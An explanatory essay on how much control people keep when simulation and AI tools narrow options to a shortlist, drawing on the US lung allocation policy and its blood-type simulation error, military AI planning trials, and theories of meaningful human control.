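# Human control when AI-run simulations narrow the options and people choose from a shortlist

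## What is left for people to do when a simulation searches and they pick?

A decision-support system is software that informs, ranks or narrows options but formally leaves the decision to a person. In some of these systems, people state what a good plan should achieve, software simulates thousands of candidate plans to predict their results, and a person picks from a handful. Uses include setting rules for who receives a donated organ and planning military operations. But the choice of goals, the predictions and the narrowing have already shaped the decision before the person sees the shortlist, and picking a different option undoes only part of that influence.

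### From criteria to a plan in force

In an invented example, a county has ten ambulances and thirty sites that could each hold one, which gives about 30 million possible plans. Together these plans form the option space, meaning everything the system could in principle consider. This space already excludes any plan that uses an eleventh ambulance or a site nobody listed.

The county board acts first by setting the criteria, which are the objectives, weights and limits the system uses to judge options. It might ask for a short average response time and a low yearly cost, and rule out any plan that leaves the hospital district uncovered. At this point the board can easily add a criterion, drop one or shift weight between two. But its members usually have no plans in front of them yet, so they can't see what they would give up by choosing a given weight.

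A simulator then predicts what each option would lead to. This one replays a year of emergency calls, sends the nearest free ambulance to each, adds up the driving time and records how long every caller waited. Calls arrive partly at random, so the program runs the year many times and averages the results. Human control at this step rests with the analysts who build the simulator and supply its data. They can change the call data, the traffic assumptions and the list of results that the program records. If the program records nothing about winter ice, any criterion the board wrote about winter ice will have no effect.

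At one minute per plan, simulating all 30 million would take about 57 years, so a search procedure tries only a portion of them, using early results to select which plans to try next. Engineers choose the procedure, its starting points and how long it runs. A filter then reduces the tested plans to a shortlist, the few options shown to the person who decides. Often a software developer who never meets the board sets the length of the list and the rule for getting onto it.

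The chooser, the person or committee that picks from the shortlist, comes in only at this stage. A chooser may also be able to reject the whole list, ask about a plan that is missing from it, or send the criteria back for another run, if the software and the deadline allow it. Managers then carry out the plan. How much they can correct afterward depends on the subject, since a county can move an ambulance back after a bad month but nobody can reassign an organ after the transplant.

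Army Times described a real tool with most of these steps in 2021, when it was still a proof of concept. The US Army's C5ISR Center was developing it with the research organisation MITRE to recommend courses of action, the military term for candidate plans that staff present to a commander. Soldiers enter their objectives, priorities and a plan of their own. The system tests different actions in a ground-combat simulation and draws a graph comparing them with the original plan. The user can select any option and watch a replay of the simulated mission, pausing it or speeding it up, before deciding whether to trust the output. Including the original plan in the comparison is useful because it gives the user one option that did not come from the search. The simulation covered only land operations. Cyberattacks were hard to model accurately, and the team had considered stand-ins such as lowering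 a unit's combat power.

### What "AI-run" can mean

The label "AI-run" covers several arrangements, and they leave the chooser with different things to check.

One approach replaces the simulator with a learned model. Engineers run the slow program on a few thousand plans, then train a neural network to predict its output from its input. The network, called a surrogate or emulator, does this without working through any of the calls. If it needs a thousandth of a second per plan, the county can score all 30 million in a little over eight hours. But the network may mispredict the simulator's output, which may itself be wrong about the county. The person choosing can have the slow program rerun the three shortlisted plans in three minutes. That will catch a plan the network overrated, but not a good plan it underrated, because that plan never reached the list.

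AI can also do the searching. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, starts with random plans, keeps the better ones, recombines them, makes small random changes and repeats this for many generations. Other methods train a model to propose promising plans directly. The simulator itself may be entirely conventional, with equations an engineer can read line by line, but it is still hard to tell how much of the option space the search never examined.

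The newest arrangement puts language models, the technology behind chatbots, inside the simulation to play the people affected. Each simulated resident gets a profile (age, health, distance from town, whether they have a car), and the model generates what that person would do if the nearest ambulance moved away, such as calling anyway or driving to the hospital. The simulation then uses these answers to update the predicted number of calls. Analysts can change the profiles and the wording of the instructions, and either change may alter the outcome. There is no slower, more exact program to compare the answers with, so analysts have to check them against data about real residents.

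A single system can combine all of these, so a chooser who knows only that the AI recommended an option knows very little about where a mistake might have entered.

### Plans that no other plan beats

Many filters start by discarding any plan if another plan is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule seems hard to object to. The remaining plans are called Pareto-efficient, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Any plan that beats one of them on one criterion does worse on another.

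| Plan | Average response time | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| North | 8 minutes | €4.0 million |
| Central | 10 minutes | €3.0 million |
| South | 11 minutes | €3.5 million |

Central is faster and cheaper than South, so South is dropped. North is faster than Central but costs more, so neither beats the other and both stay. If every criterion is written so that a higher value is better, plan *x* dominates plan *y* when *f*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *f*ᵢ(*y*) for every criterion *i* and *f*ᵢ(*x*) > *f*ᵢ(*y*) for at least one. A plan is efficient if nothing in the option space dominates it. A search that has tried only part of the space can guarantee only that none of the plans it tried dominates the ones it kept.

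The rule is attractive because it removes South without anyone having to say what a minute is worth. The chooser still has to make that judgement to pick between the remaining two plans. North costs €1 million more and saves two minutes, so it is the better plan for anyone who values a minute off the average at more than €500,000 a year.

Now suppose the board had also cared about the longest wait in any village, which is 30 minutes under North, 35 under Central and 20 under South. South would then be efficient and belong on the list, even though the plan itself hasn't changed, because efficiency depends on which criteria somebody entered. Someone shown only North and Central can't tell from those two rows that there was a plan with much shorter village waits.

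The more criteria there are, the more plans pass the filter, because a plan stays in if it beats each rival on at least one criterion. With eight or ten criteria, there can be thousands of efficient plans, and cutting them to three takes a further rule, perhaps a weighted score or a requirement that the plans differ. That rule again involves judgement, usually the developer's.

### Where the shortlist sits on the automation scale

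Engineers have had a vocabulary for dividing work between people and computers since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which dealt with remotely operated underwater machines. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they did so to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Most later writers use the shorter version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

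| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Chooses among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | Chooses among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Accepts it or looks elsewhere |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
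| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | Vetoes or lets it run |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | May never learn of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

A shortlist belongs at level 3. Level 2 wouldn't work for the ambulance problem because no committee can read 30 million plans, so the argument is about how to narrow them. Levels 3 and 4 can overlap, as when the screen lists three plans and puts a green "recommended" badge on one of them.

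Level 3 may understate the machine's control, even though it sits well within the human half of the scale. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out that fetching options looks like a humbler function than selecting one, then ask who holds the power if the machine can filter the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were. They also note that the title of the original 1978 table confined the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". A shortlist comes out of a long chain of such steps. When the software discards a plan, for example, it does so without approval and tells nobody, though an analyst could look it up in the log. That step is level 8 on the same scale, and it happens millions of times before the person makes one decision at level 3.

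Parasuraman and colleagues had partly allowed for this by giving each of four functions its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. The ambulance tool would then be highly automated in analysis, at level 3 in selection and at level 1 in action, since people still have to move the vehicles. This describes the tool more fairly than a single number does, but it still hides the discarding of options within "analysis".

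Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, raises a different objection to the scale. A single line from human to machine implies that every gain in automation takes some control away from people, and he thinks this is false. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that good design can achieve high levels of both, as with surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. By the same reasoning, someone who can change a weight, rerun the search in a minute and compare the two shortlists may have more control than a planner who spends an afternoon with a paper map. This seems possible, but Shneiderman supports his argument mainly with examples of good and bad design, so whether a given shortlist tool achieves it has to be checked case by case.

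### In, on and over the loop

Policy documents rarely cite level numbers and tend instead to promise a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields where it describes different jobs. In aviation the person prevents harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person's responses help to train the model.

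Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without them. A person is on the loop if the process runs to its end by default but they can stop or change it. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The ten-level scale treats this difference as just one more step, from level 5, where the computer waits for approval, to level 6, where it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the decision.

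By this test the chooser is in the loop, because no plan takes effect until they pick one. If the software is set to put the top-ranked plan into effect whenever nobody has picked within the hour, the same person is on the loop instead. Baum and Laux caution that the label establishes little. A mandatory signature counts as being in the loop "however routine", and occupying the right position does not by itself give anyone the information, capacity or authority to use it well.

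"Over the loop" has a less settled meaning. It usually refers to people who set the goals and limits and review overall results but don't handle single decisions. In the county, this is the board. The closest category in Baum and Laux is anticipatory control, where a person sets the range of permitted actions in advance. They count this as a form of being on the loop only if the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. If nobody can revisit the criteria once the system is running, setting them was a design choice and gives no continuing control.

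One person can hold several of these positions at once, for different processes. The chooser is in the loop for the final pick but may be on the loop for the filtering, or have no position in it at all. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) divide responsibility along similar lines in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In their account, the planner's owner and whoever set the objective are answerable for the grounds of a recommendation, while the person who adopts it and whoever delegated the authority are answerable for the decision.

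The system may not always have to wait for a person to choose. Practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agree almost unanimously that people are in the loop today, and many expect a move to on the loop, where people supervise and can intervene, as confidence grows. One of them, speaking about the energy industry, talks of learning to "incrementally release the human". These are expectations rather than measurements, and the study also reports a defence case in which national law blocks this move by requiring human responsibility for lethal decisions. For a shortlist, the move would be technically trivial, because it would take only a timer that selects an option if nobody does.

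Baum and Laux also distinguish cases by where the person's judgement comes from. A radiologist who reads the mammogram herself, alongside the software's flags, forms her own view, while a surgeon who sees the tissue through a digital overlay forms a view partly through the machine. Someone who knows the three ambulance plans only from the simulator's figures is closer to the surgeon, and may not be able to detect a bad list. The figures that would reveal a bad plan come from the same simulator that put it on the list, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, makes the person less likely to look further. Even when every plan is sound, the list may still leave little real choice. For example, if three good plans share nine of their ten sites, the county is only choosing where to put one ambulance.

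## What has happened where such systems are used?

Since 9 March 2023, a points formula has set the order in which patients across the United States are offered donor lungs. A volunteer committee chose the formula's weights with the help of software that simulated the effects of different weights. The redesign began in 2019, so the committee had years to think. In 2025, the US Air Force and its allies tested software that produces a battle plan in under a minute. Much more public information is available about the lung policy, and a good part of it concerns a mistake.

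### A score for every patient and every lung

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for sharing organs. Under its previous policy, lungs went first to compatible patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient 248 miles away who would come ahead of a sicker patient 252 miles away. The network wanted to replace such cut-offs with a single score in which distance is one factor among several.

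Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe how they helped the committee set it up. They were a joint team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the network. A patient's score for a given donor is

*score* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆

Each *r* is the patient's rating on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the number of points that attribute can contribute. The network settled on six attributes in 2019 and 2020, and the committee eventually gave them these weights:

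| Attribute | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Post-transplant outcome | Expected survival over five years with a transplant | 25 |
| Pediatric | Whether the patient is under 18 | 20 |
| Biological disadvantages | How hard the patient is to match by blood type, antibodies and height | 15 |
| Placement efficiency | Distance between the two hospitals | 10 |
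| Prior living donor | Whether the patient once donated an organ | 5 |

Even if the weights must be whole numbers that add up to 100, there are about 97 million ways to set them. The committee chooses one set, and a computer applies it to every donor. Nobody on the committee picks a patient, although a transplant centre can still decline an offer.

### Targets in, weights out

OPTN committees used to start by choosing a few sets of weights for factors such as urgency. They asked for a simulation of each set and revised those that produced bad results. Papalexopoulos and colleagues reversed this process: the committee states the outcomes it wants, and software finds weights that should produce them. They argue that people find it easier to debate deaths and travel distances than whether urgency deserves 25 points or 30. That is plausible, but the method makes the committee more dependent on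 whatever model links weights to outcomes.

The link was the Thoracic Simulated Allocation Model, a program from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses the network's data. The program replays real records of patients joining the waiting list and lungs becoming available, ranks the patients under the policy being tested, and estimates which offers surgeons accept and who dies waiting. The MIT team used the 2015 version, whose records run from 2009 to 2011, so the data were more than a decade old when the policy took effect in 2023.

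Because each run is slow, the team built a surrogate, of a much simpler kind than the neural network in the ambulance example. They generated random sets of weights, ran each set through the simulator and fitted a straight-line formula to every outcome, such as

*deaths* ≈ β₁*w*₁ + β₂*w*₂ + … + β₆*w*₆ + γ

where the βs and γ are the numbers that make the formula's squared errors as small as possible. Once every outcome has this form, finding the weights with the fewest deaths is a linear optimisation problem, which a computer solves very quickly. The user adds limits. In one example, gaps in transplant rates between age groups, sexes, height groups and blood groups may be no wider than under the old policy, the median distance may not exceed 167 nautical miles, and young children must receive at least (1 + α) × 3.96 transplants per patient-year. (A patient-year is one patient waiting for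 one year.) By raising α step by step and noting the lowest achievable number of deaths each time, the team can draw a curve of what a better deal for children would cost everyone else.

The linear formula is fast, but it treats the first point on urgency as having the same effect as the twentieth. A search for the fewest predicted deaths will also tend to select policies whose deaths the formula underestimates.

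The team made all this available through a dashboard. A user ticks targets, presses "optimize" and sees the weights and their predicted results within seconds. If no policy can meet every target, the software returns the weights that miss the targets by the least overall.

Their published example minimizes deaths while requiring a median distance of at most 200 nautical miles and at least 3.96 transplants per patient-year for children under 12. The resulting policy meets both limits and cuts simulated deaths by 13%, from 1,077 to 932. It bases priority on urgency, post-transplant survival, distance and being a child. Patients who are hard to match and those who once donated an organ apparently get no points for it, because nobody had entered a target for them. The real policy does give them points, but this illustration shows how closely the software's results follow the targets people enter.

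### Why ten points for distance?

Sending donor lungs farther lets them reach sicker patients, but it takes more time and money. To measure this trade-off, Papalexopoulos and colleagues designed a series of policies that minimised waiting-list deaths under different caps on distance, with no group disparity worse than before. Several of these policies had over 100 fewer simulated deaths a year than the old policy, with lungs travelling no farther.

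The curve also had a bend, at a placement efficiency weight of about 10%. Lower weights made lungs travel farther and saved hardly any more lives, while higher weights reduced travel but deaths rose quickly. The committee chose 10%. The bend made that look like the natural choice, though a committee more concerned about flights could reasonably have chosen a higher weight.

SRTR also simulated six complete policies using its own, newer model and records from 2018 and 2019. Three weighted urgency and post-transplant survival equally, and three gave urgency double weight. Under the old policy, 435 simulated patients died waiting.

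| Placement efficiency | Deaths, equal weights | Deaths, urgency doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

The committee chose the equal-weights policy in the top row over one with 29 fewer waiting-list deaths. Valapour and colleagues found that equal weights led to more transplants for the patients likely to live longest afterwards, so each policy had an advantage and the committee made a real choice between them.

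However, all six policies treated blood type the same way, so the committee could not learn whether that approach worked by comparing them.

### The simulation that ignored blood type

A patient with type O blood can take lungs only from a type O donor, but those lungs also suit almost anyone else. The old policy generally protected type O patients by favoring patients with the donor's exact blood type over those with a merely compatible one. The new score dropped that preference and instead gave points to patients who were hard to match.

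To help set those points, the MIT team generated 10,000 policies with random weights and estimated each blood group's transplant rate under each policy. As the weight on biological disadvantages rose, type O patients did better and the other groups did worse. A large weight widened the gaps between groups. The committee used this analysis to justify keeping the blood-type weight low, at five of the 15 points.

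Type O patients got only 0.455 of the five points, though, because difficulty was turned into a rating on a steep curve. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) gives the formula as (100^*p* − 1)/99, where *p* is the share of donors a patient can't accept. The curve reserves most of the points for patients who are incompatible with nearly every donor, which can happen with antibodies. Blood type never rules out more than about half of donors, and at *p* = 0.5 the rating is only 9%. A difference of 2% on the urgency scale was enough to cancel the type O patients' points.

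The committee had considered giving type O patients more points. It decided against this because their transplant rate rose under all six policies in SRTR's simulation, from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93, which made more points look like an unfair bonus.

The simulation was wrong because it let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so it included extra type O transplants that no surgeon would perform. Swanner traces the error to SRTR's 2021 modelling but does not make clear whether the MIT analysis of the same year shared it.

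In the six simulations, type O patients made up about 51% of recipients, but only about half of lung donors have type O blood (1,375 of 2,751 in 2019). To reach 51%, practically every type O lung would have had to go to a type O patient, just as the network was abolishing the rule that favoured this. Valapour and colleagues published the 51% figure in 2022, so a careful reader could have noticed this oddity before the policy took effect.

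### What happened to the patients

The problem was found because the committee had decided in advance to monitor transplants by blood type. In the first three months, type O patients received 276 transplants, down from 308 in the three months before, while every other group received more. Their share of type O lungs fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. They waited longer and were sicker by the time of their operation. At a meeting in July 2023, directors of lung programmes also described growing queues of type O patients.

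Estimates differ on how many transplants patients lost because of the error. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024), the network estimated roughly 35 in the first three months and never raised that figure, whereas a University of Colorado team calculated 138. The network replied that nobody can accurately predict how many patients would have received a transplant or survived under another policy. That is a fair point because the waiting list keeps changing, but it is hard to reconcile with choosing a policy by the number of deaths in simulations. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that the network had disclosed the error deep inside a monitoring report, and the network has kept its root-cause analysis confidential.

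The repair was quick by the standards of organ policy. Minutes from OPTN (2023) list 15 committee members at the 3 August meeting. SRTR needed four weeks to correct its simulator and return results, while MIT could provide figures immediately from the 2015 simulator, with the blood-type error fixed and other adjustments. The committee chose MIT's analysis but checked it against a second method, in which SRTR re-ranked the real patient lists from March to July under each proposed change.

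This also involved a shortlist. The committee's leaders considered 11 ways of awarding the five points, drawn from three broad approaches, and passed six to the full committee, all from the same approach. Members set aside two that they expected to need frequent updating, asked for more analysis of the other four and chose one. That option left the weight at five points but gave type O patients all five. The board approved the change on 22 September, and it took effect five days later, 202 days after the policy began.

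Type O transplants rose by 11.6% in the next three months, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. The median distance rose from 193 nautical miles before the new policy to 417. The committee had seen an estimate of 409, so this time the distance forecast was close.

The policy looks better overall than it does for type O patients. The table compares SRTR's simulation of the chosen policy with early results. The first-year figures are from OPTN (2024).

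| Measure | Simulated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Type O share of recipients | From 46% to 51% | From 46% to 35% in the first three months |
| Deaths on the waiting list | Down 40% | Down 29% in the first year, counting removals of patients too sick for surgery |
| Overall transplant rate | Somewhat lower | Up 16% in the first year |

Deaths fell by a large amount, but comparing one year with the next can't show how much of the fall the policy caused, because the supply of donor lungs also grew. The simulation had replayed a fixed supply. SRTR's annual report for 2024 describes a significant expansion in available donors, which would raise transplants and lower deaths under almost any scoring rule.

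By May 2025, when OPTN (2025) summarised the committee's discussion of the two-year results, about 14.5% of type O lungs were going to patients of other blood types. The figure had been 13.7% in the three months before the new policy, so the repair had returned type O patients roughly to where they started rather than improving their position, as originally promised. The committee also discussed a concern about patients with diseases of the lung's blood vessels, who were more likely than others to die or become too sick while waiting. A patient representative asked why nobody was tracking people who need a second transplant. Monitoring had revealed the blood-type error only because the committee had asked for that count, and there was no similar count for people needing a second transplant.

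Outsiders had little chance of finding the error in the simulator. In *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) call the publicly distributed version an outdated "black box" that users can't substantially modify. They have built a replacement with separate, adjustable parts.

### The board changes the weights

The committee's 10% weight for distance lasted three years. In October 2025 HRSA reported that organs were going to patients out of the official order more often, and that the increase correlated with the new lung policy. According to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the network's board responded by raising the distance weight, called placement efficiency, from 10% to 15%. It cut every other weight in proportion, so urgency fell from 25 points to 23.6 and blood type from 5 to 4.7.

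The board voted in November 2025 under an emergency procedure, before any public comment. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) objects that the lung committee had voted unanimously against the change and that initial modelling pointed to more deaths among high-risk patients. The foundation campaigns against the new weights, but a transplant centre and several organ procurement organisations raised similar concerns in comments to HRSA. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, and the comment period closed on 3 July.

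In SRTR's earlier simulations, moving from 10% to 15% with equal weights added nine deaths to 260. This is a rough guide, because those simulations used slightly different weights elsewhere and a simulator with the blood-type flaw. The board may have thought an orderly system worth that modest increase. It was free to choose a point away from the bend in the software's curve, and it did so against the advice of the people who had studied it most closely.

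Lungs were the first organ to use this kind of score, and in 2024 the network planned to extend it to all organs eventually. Work on a kidney policy cut the time to simulate one year from over six hours to about 15 seconds. At that speed, a committee could try 240 policies in an hour-long meeting, but it would still need a way to notice when the simulator was letting patients take the wrong organs.

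### Battle plans in under a minute

The Air Force calls its trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. DVIDS, the US military's media service, published the official account of the third trial of 2025, held in Las Vegas. Six company teams and one Air Force team brought planning tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked with them. A typical problem was how to get a bomber to its target. Each route has its own risks and needs its own support, such as refuelling aircraft or attacks on air defences.

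Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said the tools could produce courses of action in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. The best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options passed. (Ohlund also said "up to 90% faster", which would be nearer two minutes.)

The gap is wide enough that the tools probably had a real advantage, but the comparison favours them in several ways. It compares the best machine result with typical human performance. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, reports that the 97% came from a single vendor, which had cleaned the spreadsheets and put the written material into usable form before the software received the problem. The one-minute figure excludes that work. The trial also lasted only two weeks, and staff added airfield closures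 and delays by hand because the simulation couldn't fully handle weather.

The official account doesn't specify who judged viability, how many plans they assessed or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. War on the Rocks describes viability as essentially whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and available forces. Software should be good at assessing that, since much of it is arithmetic. But a feasible plan can still be a poor one, for instance because the enemy expects it, and a viability score wouldn't necessarily reflect that.

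First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her 80% refers to how complete a plan was, not to the share of plans that passed, which was 97%. An officer who has to complete the last fifth of a plan must work through it rather than just pick it from a list, and the headline comparison doesn't include the time this takes. War on the Rocks reports that experienced operators were still needed to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable.

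### Six thousand answers in an hour

*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports Ohlund's statement that in the 2025 trials, two vendors' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need about five hours for one problem and 100 hours for all 20. At ten seconds each, reviewing them all would still take almost 17 hours.

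Ohlund called this a 30-fold increase in the number of solutions. If he was comparing work on the same problems, people produced about 200 solutions, or ten per problem. A person can read ten solutions in ten minutes and then argue about them.

An officer can't review all 300 recommendations, so the ranking largely determines which ones get considered. The two systems ranked every recommendation by the situation and the commander's intent, meaning the purpose and desired result that a commander sets for an operation. An officer who looks at the top three sees 1% of the recommendations for that problem. Ohlund presents the large number as a way to keep options open as the situation develops. That may work if the officer can later search the other 297, but they make little difference to the decision if nobody has time to do so.

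### From trials to use

The Army has been developing its own planning tools, including the 2021 recommender. In July 2026 its research laboratory took a newer system, COA-GPT, to a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California. The official account on DVIDS describes an experimental testbed that uses generative AI to produce and compare options, intended to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. Leaders can show what they want by drawing on a shared map, which might convey a commander's purpose better than a set of numerical weights. The account doesn't include test results or details of how the system scores its options and how many of them an officer sees. The laboratory says it still has to study how such tools shift the responsibilities of planning staffs.

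The Pentagon launched another system, Agent Network, in June 2026. War on the Rocks describes it as continuously scanning intelligence and operational systems and turning the results into options for commanders within seconds, while leaving target selection to human judgement. If that description is right, Agent Network also influences whether and when a decision comes up, because it can present an option before anyone has asked for one. Commanders would then depend on it to flag situations that call for a choice, as well as to suggest what to do about them.

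### What the extra time bought

| | Lung policy | Battle planning |
|---|---|---|
| Time to choose | Years for the first version, 11 weeks from the first monitoring report to the repair | Minutes, sometimes less |
| Who chooses | A committee, then a board | Usually one commander, with a staff |
| Public record | Weights, minutes, simulations and monitoring reports | Official press accounts and a few headline figures |
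| Later correction | The policy can change, but a lung can't go to someone else | Possible until forces act on the plan |

Having plenty of time did not make the lung committee's decision safe. Its members had medical expertise and had even worried about the right group of patients, but they dropped the idea of extra points because the simulation results reassured them. More meetings wouldn't have helped much if everyone was looking at the same wrong numbers. Somebody needed to check the simulated transplants for matches that could never happen, and a second committee might also have skipped that check.

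The slower pace did help after the policy began. The network could compare the results of hundreds of transplants a month with the forecast, and surgeons and patients could complain about what they saw. Because the network published its data, the Colorado researchers could challenge its estimate of the harm. A commander gets much less feedback. Each operation gives one result, which also depends on what the enemy did, and nobody tries the rejected plans. If a planning tool had a flaw as basic as the blood-type error, the flaw could take many operations to show up, and outsiders would probably not hear about it.

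In exercises, the Air Force could have independent officers judge machine and human plans without knowing which were which, and publish how often the judges disagreed. It could also use some of the 18 minutes it saves per plan to check the assumptions behind it. War on the Rocks proposes that the Pentagon test a smaller, AI-assisted staff at one headquarters. The cuts would fall mainly on people who produce information and least on those with the experience to challenge it.

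## What makes human control meaningful?

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 while urging the UK government to regulate weapons that select and attack targets on their own. He wanted people to have meaningful control over each attack.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for UN delegates, Roff and Moyes (2016) base the demand for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no control in any substantive sense. The second premise also applies to shortlists, since people can pick the top plan of three just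 as mechanically.

Roff and Moyes left the word "meaningful" open so that governments could negotiate what it should require. They suggested that control is stronger when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, the user has accurate information, a person can act and intervene in time, and people can be held accountable afterwards. They also insisted that someone apply legal judgement to each attack, so a general's approval of the overall campaign doesn't meet the requirement. By the same standard, someone would have to judge the plan a planning tool produces, even if people had set the tool's criteria.

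The phrase has since spread to other fields, including medicine and driverless vehicles (Wood 2026, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*). By 2025, however, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons preferred "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, writes that the general purpose of meaningful control is to avoid responsibility gaps, where no moral agent is responsible for what a system did.

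### Tracking and tracing

Much of the later philosophical work builds on a definition from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They reject being "in the loop" as a test of meaningful control because a person can influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. Someone who picks from a shortlist but had no say in how the options were filtered may be in that position.

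Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt their definition from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own, rather than the result of drugs or brainwashing. The definition sets two corresponding conditions for systems. Under the tracking condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", as well as to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, people must be able to trace whatever the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation who has a proper moral understanding of it.

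Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, quotes a later and more precise version of tracing, which requires at least one person who can both understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it. The lung committee's members knew why blood type matters to a patient, but they didn't know that the simulator allowed impossible matches. Their first policy therefore seems to fail this condition, unless someone else in the chain met it.

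Kozlovski also explains that "system" here covers the surrounding people and institutions as well as the software. A shortlist arrangement as a whole can therefore satisfy tracking even if the software ignores an important reason, provided the chooser notices the reason and can act on it.

### Four conditions for the person

Tracking and tracing describe the whole arrangement, while Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the person. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and assume that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk. A person's oversight is effective if and only if all four of these conditions hold:

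| Condition | What the person needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make enough of a difference to the thing at stake | A stop button that doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation they are deciding about | Not knowing what an intervention would do |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on any available course and carry it out | Exhaustion, or a job so dull that nobody could stay attentive |
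| Fitting intentions | Intentions that suit the role | Ill will or a conflict of interest |

Sterz and colleagues equate having causal power, epistemic access and self-control with being morally responsible, so they sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". They deliberately don't specify how much power and knowledge is enough, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing a university admissions tool require different amounts.

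They also distinguish pseudo-options, which only seem to influence the outcome, from real options that happen to be unattractive. A worker at the stop button can halt a whole production line for no reason, even though doing so would be foolish. Likewise, a shortlist may contain a real way to avoid some harm that requires a sacrifice nobody would want to make.

### Three plans and a closed bridge

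Suppose one official does both jobs in the ambulance example. She sets the criteria in spring, and in autumn the software gives her three plans. Each saves money by closing the station on the far side of the river and serving the villages there from the town. But over the summer, the roads department announced that the only bridge will close for four months. The simulator replays last year's calls on last year's roads, so its figures don't reflect the closure.

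In spring she could have required a station on the far side, but she had no reason to. In autumn she has a reason, but she can't keep the station if she must pick one of the three plans. She had the power and the knowledge at different times, so she never had effective control over what happens to the villages.

The result changes if she has more than a pick:

| Condition | Must pick one plan | May also reject all three | May also change the inputs and search again |
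|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Only over matters on which the plans differ | Can keep the far station by keeping the present arrangement | Can look for a better plan that keeps the station |
| Epistemic access | Knows about the bridge but not about the discarded plans | No change | Can compare results with the bridge open and closed |
| Self-control | Holds if she is alert | No change | No change |
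| Fitting intentions | Hold if she wants good service for the whole county | She may be reluctant to reject the results of her own criteria | She may be reluctant to admit that the criteria need changing |
| Tracking | Fails, because nothing she can do responds to the closure | Holds for the closure, but the county loses any improvement | Holds if the simulator can represent the closure |
| Tracing | Holds only if she understands the simulator's limits | No change | Easier to satisfy, because she can test the simulator |

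The value of a right to reject depends on what happens after a rejection. In this case, the far station stays open. If the present arrangement also depended on the bridge, rejecting the plans would not help the villages. When the choice is about a donated lung, rejecting every option could waste it.

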